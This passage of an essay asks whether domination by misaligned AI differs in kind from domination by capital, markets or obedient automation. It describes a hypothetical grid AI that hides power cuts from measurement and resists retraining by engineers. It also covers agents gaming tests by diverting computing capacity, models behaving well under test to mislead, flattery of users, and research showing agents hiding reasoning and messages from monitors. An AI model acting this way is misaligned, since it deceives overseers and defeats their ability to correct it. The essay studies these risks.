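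This would continue until the systems needed a person for something. If 2% of the robots broke down each month in ways that only people could repair, half would be out of action in just under three years. At 0.1% a month, it would take about 58 years. Mines have no goals, but they can similarly keep farmers out of a field long after the army that laid them has left.

Only the owners could end the arrangement, and they could do so at any time by ordering the systems to stop. If everyone else refused to cooperate, the owners would lose nothing they needed, and their guards would never desert.

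A misaligned AI system that controls its own power supply and repairs would also carry on, and it might not even detect the change. An order to stop would fail no matter who gave it, including the system's makers. If people went further than La Boétie advised and cut a power line, the system would look for another source of power. Its unintended goal therefore makes a practical difference, because the obedient systems keep going only while nobody with authority tells them to stop.

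| What people are subject to | After everyone stops cooperating | Whose refusal alone could end it | Would an order to stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market of human firms | Stops almost at once | Most of those who work, trade and enforce property rights | Only if people enforced it |
| Corporation | Stops almost at once | Its staff | Yes, if the board gives it and staff obey |
| Obedient automated economy | Continues until it needs a person | Anyone it still needs for repairs | Yes, if the owners give it |
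| Misaligned AI with its own power and repairs | Continues | Nobody's | No |

The experiment leaves premise 1 intact, but it counts against the view that machine goals are what free domination from its dependence on people. The obedient economy contains no misaligned agent, yet it also continues without human cooperation, at least for a time. It depends on people having built the machines and given the orders, but people also built the misaligned system, and their past help does not give them the power to refuse now in either case.

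### Gradual disempowerment

Societies would probably automate their economies one step at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others, describes how people might lose their influence in the process without any AI system trying to seize it. A law firm that replaces its clerks with AI can charge less than one that does not. A minister who takes advice from AI may govern better, and an army that waits for human officers to decide may lose to one that doesn't. Each step is reasonable for whoever takes it, and people who hold out lose ground to those who don't. Companies that grow rich this way can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to protect human jobs.

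Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment, defended the idea in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries with educated and fairly free citizens had better armies and more productive economies.

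Suppose a state raises £100 billion a year, £70 billion of it from taxes on wages and workers' spending. A general strike would cost it almost £6 billion a month. If automation reduces the £70 billion to £6 billion and taxes on AI profits make up the difference, the state is as rich as before, but the same strike would cost it only £500 million a month. Citizens would still have the legal right to strike, but much less reason to expect the government to respond.

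Duvenaud expects the early stages to be pleasant for most people, as goods and services get cheaper. The danger comes later, for several reasons:

- People without jobs could influence the government mainly by campaigning. They would have a great deal of free time and AI systems to help them, so governments might come to see protest as a threat to their survival. Governments would also no longer need people to move about freely in order to get to work.
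- If everyone lived on payments from a fixed public fund, one group's gain would be another's loss. People would have a reason to argue that their neighbours deserved less.
- Once the machine economy had grown enough to make land or energy scarce, keeping people alive would mean giving up more and more. Duvenaud imagines a family on an acre of land whose neighbours consider it criminally wasteful, because the same acre could support millions of digital minds.

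Aligning each AI system with its owner would not prevent any of this. A company whose AI obeyed it perfectly would still have higher costs if, out of kindness, it kept human staff, much like the mill owner who refused to lengthen the working day. Similarly, Duvenaud expects competition to force any governing party to do much the same things, so he does not fear one particular party coming to power.

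He estimates a 70–80% chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100. This estimate covers more than the danger from obedient AI, because he thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose some of their influence and then fail to align a more powerful system.

### Replacing people as the real novelty

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a rival view, that AI domination is new because machines replace people, and that it hardly matters whether the machines have goals of their own.

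*The benevolence of the butcher*, a post on LessWrong, makes the case in terms of bargaining. Machines have so far multiplied what a worker can produce, sometimes by a factor of thousands, but "a thousand times zero is zero", so owners have always needed workers. They have also needed customers. Ordinary people have shared in the gains from industry because of these needs and much conflict. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence.

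If AI could do everything workers do, its owners would no longer need workers. In the post's scenario, 10,000 people own all the advanced AI and robots. They could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be useless because the owners would not need the strikers' labour. Revolts would be useless too, because robot soldiers would not change sides out of pity for the crowd. The owners might choose to pay everyone a basic income, but then everyone else would depend on their benevolence.

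A critic of capitalism could accept nearly all of this. Owners would rule non-owners, as Marx said they did, and more securely than the mill owners of his time. But his theory would have to change substantially, because it treats workers as indispensable to capital, and owners would no longer need non-owners' labor.

The most interesting option in the post is to give every citizen a piece of a cryptographic key, a secret code that the AI systems would require before accepting any order. Thousands or millions of people could then block an order by withholding their pieces, but no single person should be able to paralyse the country. According to the post, it is unclear how to make this work. If it worked, owners would again need the cooperation of many other people, as La Boétie's tyrant did. But the key would protect people only from systems that obey orders, and a misaligned system might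 act without any.

### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises the most serious objection to it. The notes argue that no convincing version of the story has obedient AI disempowering humanity as a whole, because each one either depends on misaligned AI or ends with a few people in charge.

The economic part of the objection is that people would still have most of the money even if AI systems did all the work. If the systems owned nothing, all the income would go to the people who own them. If the systems earned wages, copying them could be so quick that competition among them would push wages down to the cost of running a computer. If wages stayed higher than that, governments could tax them heavily. People could also keep some control over culture through their spending, because audiences would tend to abandon films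 and ideas that harmed them.

The political part concerns the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, they have truthful AI advisers, far cleverer than any human, that can warn them before they lose control. They are also few enough to make a deal with one another. A guess in the notes is that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

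Duvenaud doubts that legal ownership would protect people for long. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the wealth that industrialization created went to others. Kings with absolute power also eventually became figureheads.

If AI is obedient, though, the example of kings supports his critics. Kings gave up power largely because they needed other people, who paid taxes and fought wars and could demand something in return. Obedient machines would demand nothing, so their owners would have less reason to share power than any king had. The comparison works better if the machines have interests of their own, but then the danger depends on misalignment, as stated in the notes. Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people could live off a small share of the machine economy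 forever.

This objection should reassure mainly the owners. Someone who owns no AI and whose work nobody wants has lost most of their influence, even if a few dozen others have kept theirs. The notes accept this and call it concentration of power. So part of the disagreement is about whether "human disempowerment" means all humans losing power or most of them.

The notes also suggest that people can deal with a gradual problem as it develops, when they will understand it better and have AI to help. This is sensible advice for problems that do not weaken the people who have to solve them, but the workers in the tax example could have won almost any concession before automation and very little after it. According to the notes, everyone would have a strong incentive to act if everyone were losing power. But by their own account, it is likelier that a few people would keep their power, and those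 people would have no such incentive.

The notes give more weight to a version of gradual disempowerment in which about twenty leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they flatter their users, play down long-term risks and spend some resources on aims of their own. People get used to this and come to think it is fine. Those who insist on truthful AI use less of it, start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy.

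This might not last, partly because developers would also have millions of AI systems working on alignment. Nearly aligned systems might well help finish the job, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage it, which would lead to an ordinary AI takeover. But the notes acknowledge that people might not use a solution even if they had one. A company that profits from flattery, for example, would have little reason to adopt a method for making its products honest.

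### When AI power takes power from people

An AI takeover, like gradual disempowerment, raises the question of what machines would want from people. Bales points out that an AI system could become very powerful without anyone else becoming less so, because power *to* do things differs from power *over* people. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains power to do many things, and so do the patients who recover. The usual argument about AI supports only the prediction that AI systems will seek power to do things, because this is what money and computing capacity provide. A further argument is needed to explain why people would lose power.

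One explanation is that AI systems might seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales observes that this requires the systems' abilities to fall in a "Goldilocks zone". A system that is too weak cannot control people, while one that is strong enough may neither benefit from their work nor be threatened by their anger. This zone may not exist, or AI might pass through it quickly.

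Within the zone, refusal still matters. A system that needs human workers is vulnerable to strikes, and one that attacks people risks retaliation, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Either might therefore pay people rather than use force. Countries often find it cheaper to trade with their neighbours than to invade them, although trade can also be a way to gain power over them.

The other explanation does not need the zone. A system might take the land, energy or materials that people need to live, regardless of what those people do. Whether it would do so depends on what Bales calls the scope of its goals. A system that wants to give good advice on one share trade within the next minute has little use for more resources, but one that wants as much money as possible, for as long as possible, could use all there are. Bales regards it as an open question whether AI systems will have goals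 of the second sort, and thinks the case for radical disempowerment is speculative without them.

Bales also distinguishes two losses that people could suffer even if nobody told them what to do. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a decent daily life. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. An AI civilisation that took the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to us would disenfranchise humanity without incapacitating anyone. One that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would do both to us.

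The more independent an AI system is, the less reason it has to rule people in the ordinary sense of making them do things. A system that ran its own power supply and repairs could still dominate everyone on Pettit's definition, but it would not need their obedience, so refusing to obey would give them no bargaining power.

### What AI still needs from people

No current AI system is close to this independent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on computers that people owned, powered and repaired, and when the company shut them out, some of them just waited.

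Electricity would fail first if people stopped working. A large AI data centre uses as much power as a city. People operate the power stations, balance supply and demand on the grid, and keep gas flowing through the pipelines. Data centres have backup generators, but these typically hold only enough diesel for a day or two. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer.

The AI's hardware would then need repairs. In a building with tens of thousands of chips, some part is nearly always failing, and technicians replace the chips, cables and cooling pumps. Software can move work away from a broken chip, but it cannot mend a pump. Robots can do some of these jobs, though nobody has shown that they can keep a large data centre running by themselves, let alone the power station that supplies it.

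A lack of new chips would take longer to matter, since existing ones can work for years, but chips are also the hardest thing for machines to produce alone. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it prints their finest patterns with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Both rely on specialised suppliers in many countries and on engineers who know how to repair the machines when they fail. An AI system that could run a data centre but not this supply chain would slowly lose computing power as its chips failed.

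*The benevolence of the butcher* considers deliberately keeping things this way by allowing AI that thinks but banning robots that can replace manual workers. People would still have to produce the food, minerals and steel, so they would keep their leverage. The post argues that a society unable to stop itself from building such AI would probably build the robots too. It also notes the irony that a technology meant to free people from toil would send them back to the fields and mines.

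Most AI systems would stop within days if everyone stopped cooperating, but this gives people less control than it seems to. The staff of a power station cannot tell which part of their output powers a misaligned agent, and an agent that copied itself to rented computers in ten countries would rely on thousands of people who did not know it existed. These people could be sure of stopping it only by cutting off hospitals and water pumps as well. Just as a weaver who refuses to sell linen goes hungry, people will lose more by switching AI off as hospitals, payrolls and food deliveries come to depend on it, even while it still needs them to keep it running.

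## Whether misaligned agency makes a difference of kind

Premise 3 is that domination changes in kind once it no longer depends on human action. A critic can accept that AI systems may one day manage without people and still argue that domination by a misaligned AI system would differ only in degree from the domination by capital that people already live under. The title of Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026) sums up this position, and Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* calls the nightmare of superintelligence "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up".

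### What "different in kind" could mean

A "difference of kind" might mean only that two things are made of different stuff. Capital's power consists of what people do, and the power of a fully independent AI system would not, so premise 3 would be true but trivial. Similarly, whether head office sends a factory its orders by post or by telephone makes no difference to how far it dominates the workers.

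A difference of kind might mean a large enough difference of degree. In *Capital*, Marx accepts Hegel's law that changes in quantity become changes in quality beyond a certain point. He says that an employer who has to work alongside the hired hands is only a "small master", and becomes a capitalist once he has enough money to stop doing that work. So a Marxist cannot dismiss the novelty of AI domination just by showing that a series of small steps connects it to the power loom.

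Some Marxists think AI may take capitalism past such a point. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argued that AI was becoming part of the infrastructure on which all business depends, as railways did in the nineteenth century. In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Justie asked Dyer-Witheford whether the result would differ from earlier capitalism in kind or only in degree. Dyer-Witheford answered that capitalism often changes how it works, as when digital technology succeeded the assembly line, and that AI could bring another such change. But he also said that AI might gradually hollow out wage labour and leave "a labor force without force". Over centuries, capital might discard the people it once drove off the land and into factories.

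Like gradual disempowerment, that would be a large change but would not require AI systems to have goals of their own.

A more useful meaning of "different in kind" comes from medicine. Flu and bacterial pneumonia both cause fever and coughing, and flu can lead to pneumonia. Doctors still classify them as different diseases because people can catch either without the other, the two take different courses, and antibiotics kill bacteria but not the flu virus. A mild and a severe case of flu differ only in degree. We can apply the same tests to capital and misaligned AI by asking whether either danger can exist without the other, whether they respond alike to people who resist, and whether the same remedies work on both. Even if capitalism causes misalignment, as flu can cause pneumonia, the two could still differ in kind.

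### Whether either danger can exist without the other

Suppose an electricity company is jointly owned by its staff and has no competitors. The staff train an AI system to run the grid, and score it by how few power cuts customers report. The system learns to let power cuts fall on districts where the telephones fail along with the electricity, so customers there can't report them. It also learns that engineers will retrain it if they find out, and it controls enough of the grid to stop them. The workers now face a misaligned system for which no capitalist is responsible.

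People have responded to bad measures in much the same way in economies without capitalists. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that Soviet factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners measured their output in tons.

A Marxist may reply that no such company exists, since even a cooperative has to buy its chips on the world market and even a state laboratory has foreign rivals. This reply concerns how likely the case is. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gives two reasons to expect that someone will build misaligned powerful AI: alignment seems to be a hard technical problem, and many developers might build powerful AI. Capitalism has more to do with the number of developers than with the difficulty of alignment.

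Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of releasing a misaligned system that nobody can stop. With twenty competing developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 5% for a single public laboratory. Ending competition could therefore remove most of the danger, but not all of it. If the public laboratory built twenty systems, each with the same independent risk, the chance would rise back to about 64%.

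The opposite case is a capitalist economy in which every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI that works as intended could gradually corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s the University of California, Davis developed a mechanical tomato harvester that worked just as its designers wanted but cost more than small growers could afford. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

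*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a much larger version of this risk, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions without any malicious superintelligence. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds that aligned systems can be harmful as a group. If twenty investors each tell an obedient trading agent to sell before the others do, the agents may cause a crash that none of the investors wanted.

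So each danger can exist without the other, and misaligned AI cannot simply *be* capitalism. But the two may still be dangers of the same kind. A worker can have a domineering employer and a decent landlord, or the reverse, and a Marxist would still attribute the power of both employers and landlords to property.

### How each responds to resistance

In 1981 French voters elected François Mitterrand, a socialist whose government raised the minimum wage and nationalised banks and large companies. Investors moved money abroad. The government devalued the franc three times and turned to austerity in 1983. Anyone who expected the franc to fall had a reason to sell francs, whatever they thought of socialism, so the investors did not have to conspire.

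Market pressure can also hurt a government that helps the rich. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts, which would have benefited the rich most, without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and within a month Liz Truss, the prime minister, had announced her resignation. An agent that wanted to protect the rich would probably have found a less damaging way to correct a government that was cutting their taxes. In both countries investors were trying to avoid losses, and it did not matter much whose side the government was on.

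Investors may sell a currency as soon as polls show a socialist ahead, so AI systems would not be alone in acting before a reform. But a falling currency is public, and nobody chooses it as the response most likely to defeat the government. An investor who kept francs to give Mitterrand false confidence would have lost money. A single agent, such as a misaligned AI, could accept a small loss now because it expected to gain more later, and it could hide its reasons.

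This matters a great deal for learning by trial and error. A government that does not know how investors will react to a 5% tax on wealth can start with 1% and count how much money leaves. The trial is imperfect, because some investors will leave their money in place if they expect the tax to be temporary. But few would do so to mislead the government about how they would react to the next tax. A misaligned AI system that knew it was on trial could behave well in order to mislead the people testing it about how it would behave later.

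According to Workers Power's *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a socialist review of a book by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two conclude from this that developers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to escape, but need them to work the first time on a system strong enough to escape. AlgorithmWatch reports a similar view, that misaligned agents would pose "radically different governance problems", which people must prevent because they could not react to them fast enough.

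Compared with a market, then, a misaligned agent would respond to resistance in a different way. Organised capitalists are another matter, because firms and their associations can be agents too. They have anticipated opponents, concealed their aims and acted first:

- In September 1970 the American company ITT offered up to $1 million toward any US government plan to keep Salvador Allende, a socialist who had just won the most votes in Chile's election, from becoming president.
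- American cigarette companies publicly denied for decades what their own researchers had told them about smoking.
- Nolan, in *Capitalists Implicitly Expect Us to Save Them From Themselves*, writes that the AI industry's spending on the 2026 US elections went mostly to Republicans, and that even its bipartisan spending was meant to head off regulation.

Nolan also notes that the financial firm Citadel expects democratic governments to step in if AI destroys too many jobs, but that its owner is one of the biggest donors to the Republican Party. Nolan thinks such people are working to prevent the intervention their forecasts rely on.

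An AI system that deceived regulators would thus be doing something familiar, though perhaps much faster and better. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further, arguing that language models learn the behaviour people call misalignment from human exchange, and that the risk arises when technology amplifies such behaviour faster than institutions can govern it. The paper may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but that doesn't settle whether old safeguards, such as the tendency of conspiracies to leak, still work.

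ITT's plans came out in 1972 because somebody gave the company's memos to the journalist Jack Anderson. A paralegal who worked on a cigarette maker's files copied thousands of pages and smuggled them out. Companies need people to type, file and check their secrets, and some of those people have consciences. An independent AI system would not need them, so if domination no longer depended on human action, people could lose both refusal and exposure by insiders as checks on it.

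For now, though, AI agents are in one respect easier to monitor than a company's board, because they write down much of their reasoning, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. In *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, Villarreal (2023) expects advanced AI to remain intelligible. Villarreal, a Marxist, thinks language models are already subjects of a sort because they take on roles when people address them, but rejects the idea of an incomprehensible machine god. On this view, someone who read the thoughts of an AI that was destroying the world could follow its reasons, which might be clichéd.

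Großmann cites less reassuring research. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing, monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it, and agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. People can't count on reading the plans of a system that has a reason to conceal them. Even so, a deceptive AI system looks closer in kind to a deceptive company than either does to a market.

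### Whether the same remedies work

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, argue that people confuse two sorts of complaint about AI. Some complaints are about the technology, such as when AI systems mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks. Others are about incentives under capitalism, such as who pays for the electricity and whether developers take publishers' work without paying. The same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

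Sanders and Schneier reject pauses in AI research, bans on new data centres and government screening of advanced models. They think these proposals ignore the social problems that govern how AI develops, and that China's success with freely downloadable models shows that promising restraint is futile. They want to steer AI toward the public benefit without slowing it. They argue that companies should pay the environmental costs of AI, governments should tax the profits properly and enforce antitrust law, and corporations should have legal duties to more than their majority shareholders. They also point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data and hydropower.

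This position follows from their view that the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies is "the greatest existential risk facing society today", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (2026). Schneier (2026) adds in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* that whether AI supports or diminishes human agency depends mostly on the economic system.

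The distinction is useful, but their list of technological problems leaves out systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Their example of popular models that flatter users comes close, and they say developers choose to train models that way. A public laboratory could choose differently, but it would still need a measure of honesty that a model could not satisfy by only seeming honest.

Some of the reforms might even make misalignment more dangerous. Suppose that antitrust action breaks five AI companies into twenty. If each developer has a 5% chance of releasing a misaligned system that nobody can stop, the overall chance rises from 23% to 64%. Power over the industry would be less concentrated, but more developers would have the opportunity to make a fatal mistake. Conversely, the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would make AI easier to control by gathering the most powerful computers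 in a few monitored places, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever ran those places. A remedy for one danger can therefore aggravate the other, which is good evidence that the two dangers are different.

Other reforms could help with both problems. Sanders and Schneier don't want to slow AI, but their proposals might, because developers who had to pay the full environmental cost of training would probably train fewer enormous models. Their argument from China shows only that the United States cannot stop AI alone, which is as much a reason to seek an agreement with China as to give up on restraint.

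#### The Marxist rejoinder

Marxists can answer that technical remedies will fail as long as competition governs the laboratories. Workers Power accepts that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, but holds that alignment is impossible while capitalists have a monopoly on AI. It calls the proposed treaty utopian because companies must release new models quickly to keep their investors, and states are also racing one another. It wants to expropriate the laboratories and data centres and put them under the control of workers and users. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) also takes the danger seriously, and expresses hope that organised labour and state regulation can together counter it.

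OpenAI is a good example of what they fear. It began as a non-profit, and in November 2023 its board, which had no duty to enrich investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. As O'Sullivan recounts in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire Altman and anyone who came with him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him left. The company's constitution had given the board its independence from investors as a safeguard, but this failed once it conflicted with the interests of the main funder.

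An economist at the Bank for International Settlements has made a version of the rejoinder precise. In the model that Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, sets out, each firm gives an AI agent a computing capacity *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem, and uses the rest for the firm's business. It chooses *b* to maximise

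*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀),

where Π is the firm's profit and *m* is the share of income that people expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits all firms. The last term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which is worth nothing to the owner. The constant ψ determines how much the agent cares about that score, and *b*₀ how quickly the score stops growing.

The agent keeps diverting capacity until one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it adds to the score. If *r* is the expected profit from one more useful unit, the agent stops when *r* = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*). The following figures are invented for illustration, with *A* = 100 and *b*₀ = 10.

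| Situation | ψ | *r* | Units diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Wages fall, so useful work earns more | 40 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Firms face a 25% chance of losing 80% of income | 40 | 1.6 | 15 |
| One firm checks its agent more closely | 30 | 2.0 | 5 |
| All firms do so, and wages rise | 30 | 1.8 | 7 |

The market restrains the agents to some extent. When they divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human work, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. But diversion also makes a common disaster more likely, and this prospect makes diversion more attractive because a disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores.

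Pinter finds that spending more on checking the agents does not necessarily make people better off, because wages rise when every firm does it, which removes part of the benefit. Moving some money from new capacity to checking can help if firms do it together. A single firm has too little reason to do so, since it bears only a small part of the harm from a disaster its agent makes more likely. Marxists have long said that competition prevents owners from doing what would be good for everyone.

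The model also shows the limit of the rejoinder, because if workers owned the firms, ψ would be no smaller and the firms' agents would want the same useless score. Workers who planned together might install less capacity and check it better, but they would still need effective ways to check it. Pinter assumes that the agents are misaligned, so the model cannot show that they will be. It also doesn't show that less AI is always better, since in an example with two industries the market builds too little capacity in one of them.

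Social change may thus be necessary for technical remedies to succeed, but it cannot replace them. Some people who put economics first seem to accept this. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that aligning AI with human values requires first aligning the economy with them. They would give up economic growth as a goal and turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. But they also want AI to seek enough of several things rather than maximize one, and they prefer AI tools to agents that make decisions. These last two proposals concern how AI is designed, and a collectively owned laboratory could still design it badly.

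Like Duvenaud, Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning the machines would by default keep humans in charge. This doubt applies to public as well as private owners if they have to compete.

#### Refusing to build

Not all socialists want to take control of AI. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticizes socialists for treating technology as a neutral tool that better institutions can simply put to better use. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund to hold half of AI companies' stock, and calls for a movement against AI.

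*Inhuman Power* has similar doubts. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, it disagrees with leftists who play down AI by pointing to the people hidden behind it, and with those who expect AI to deliver communism. It takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI would make humanity "outdated hardware" for capital. It argues that AI will be hard to turn to communist ends, because only capitalism has a built-in drive to hire workers and then replace them with machines, and that a basic income combined with ecological planning is inadequate. Dyer-Witheford, one of the book's authors, told Justie that the political answer is "not acceleration but refusal", citing strikes by gig workers and protests by technology workers.

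A safety researcher who wants developers to stop could join such a protest, since not building the system is a remedy for both dangers. Dangers with the same remedy can still differ in kind, just as cholera and typhoid are different diseases though clean water prevents both. The researcher would disagree with the Marxist Dyer-Witheford about when to resume development, because Dyer-Witheford wants refusal to make room for collective control of AI, while the researcher would also want to know that the collective was able to control it.

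### Capitalists, markets and obedient machines

The remedy test supports a difference of kind. The resistance test does too, but only if "capital" means the market rather than organised capitalists. Another useful comparison for misaligned AI is the obedient automated economy, which could also do without most people's cooperation.

| Test | Misaligned AI and the market | Misaligned AI and organised capitalists | Misaligned AI and obedient AI |
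|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate dangers, perhaps of one kind | Separate dangers, perhaps of one kind | Separate dangers, perhaps of one kind |
| Resistance | Kind | Mostly degree | Degree, since owners could order their systems to deceive |
| Remedy | Kind | Kind | Kind |

The last column counts against premise 3 as stated. Neither the obedient economy nor the misaligned system rules through the actions of the people it dominates, so premise 3's standard puts them in the same category. Yet a revolution that gave the public the owners' passwords would end domination in the obedient economy but not under the misaligned system. Misaligned goals therefore take away both the power to refuse and the possibility of ending domination by changing who gives the orders.
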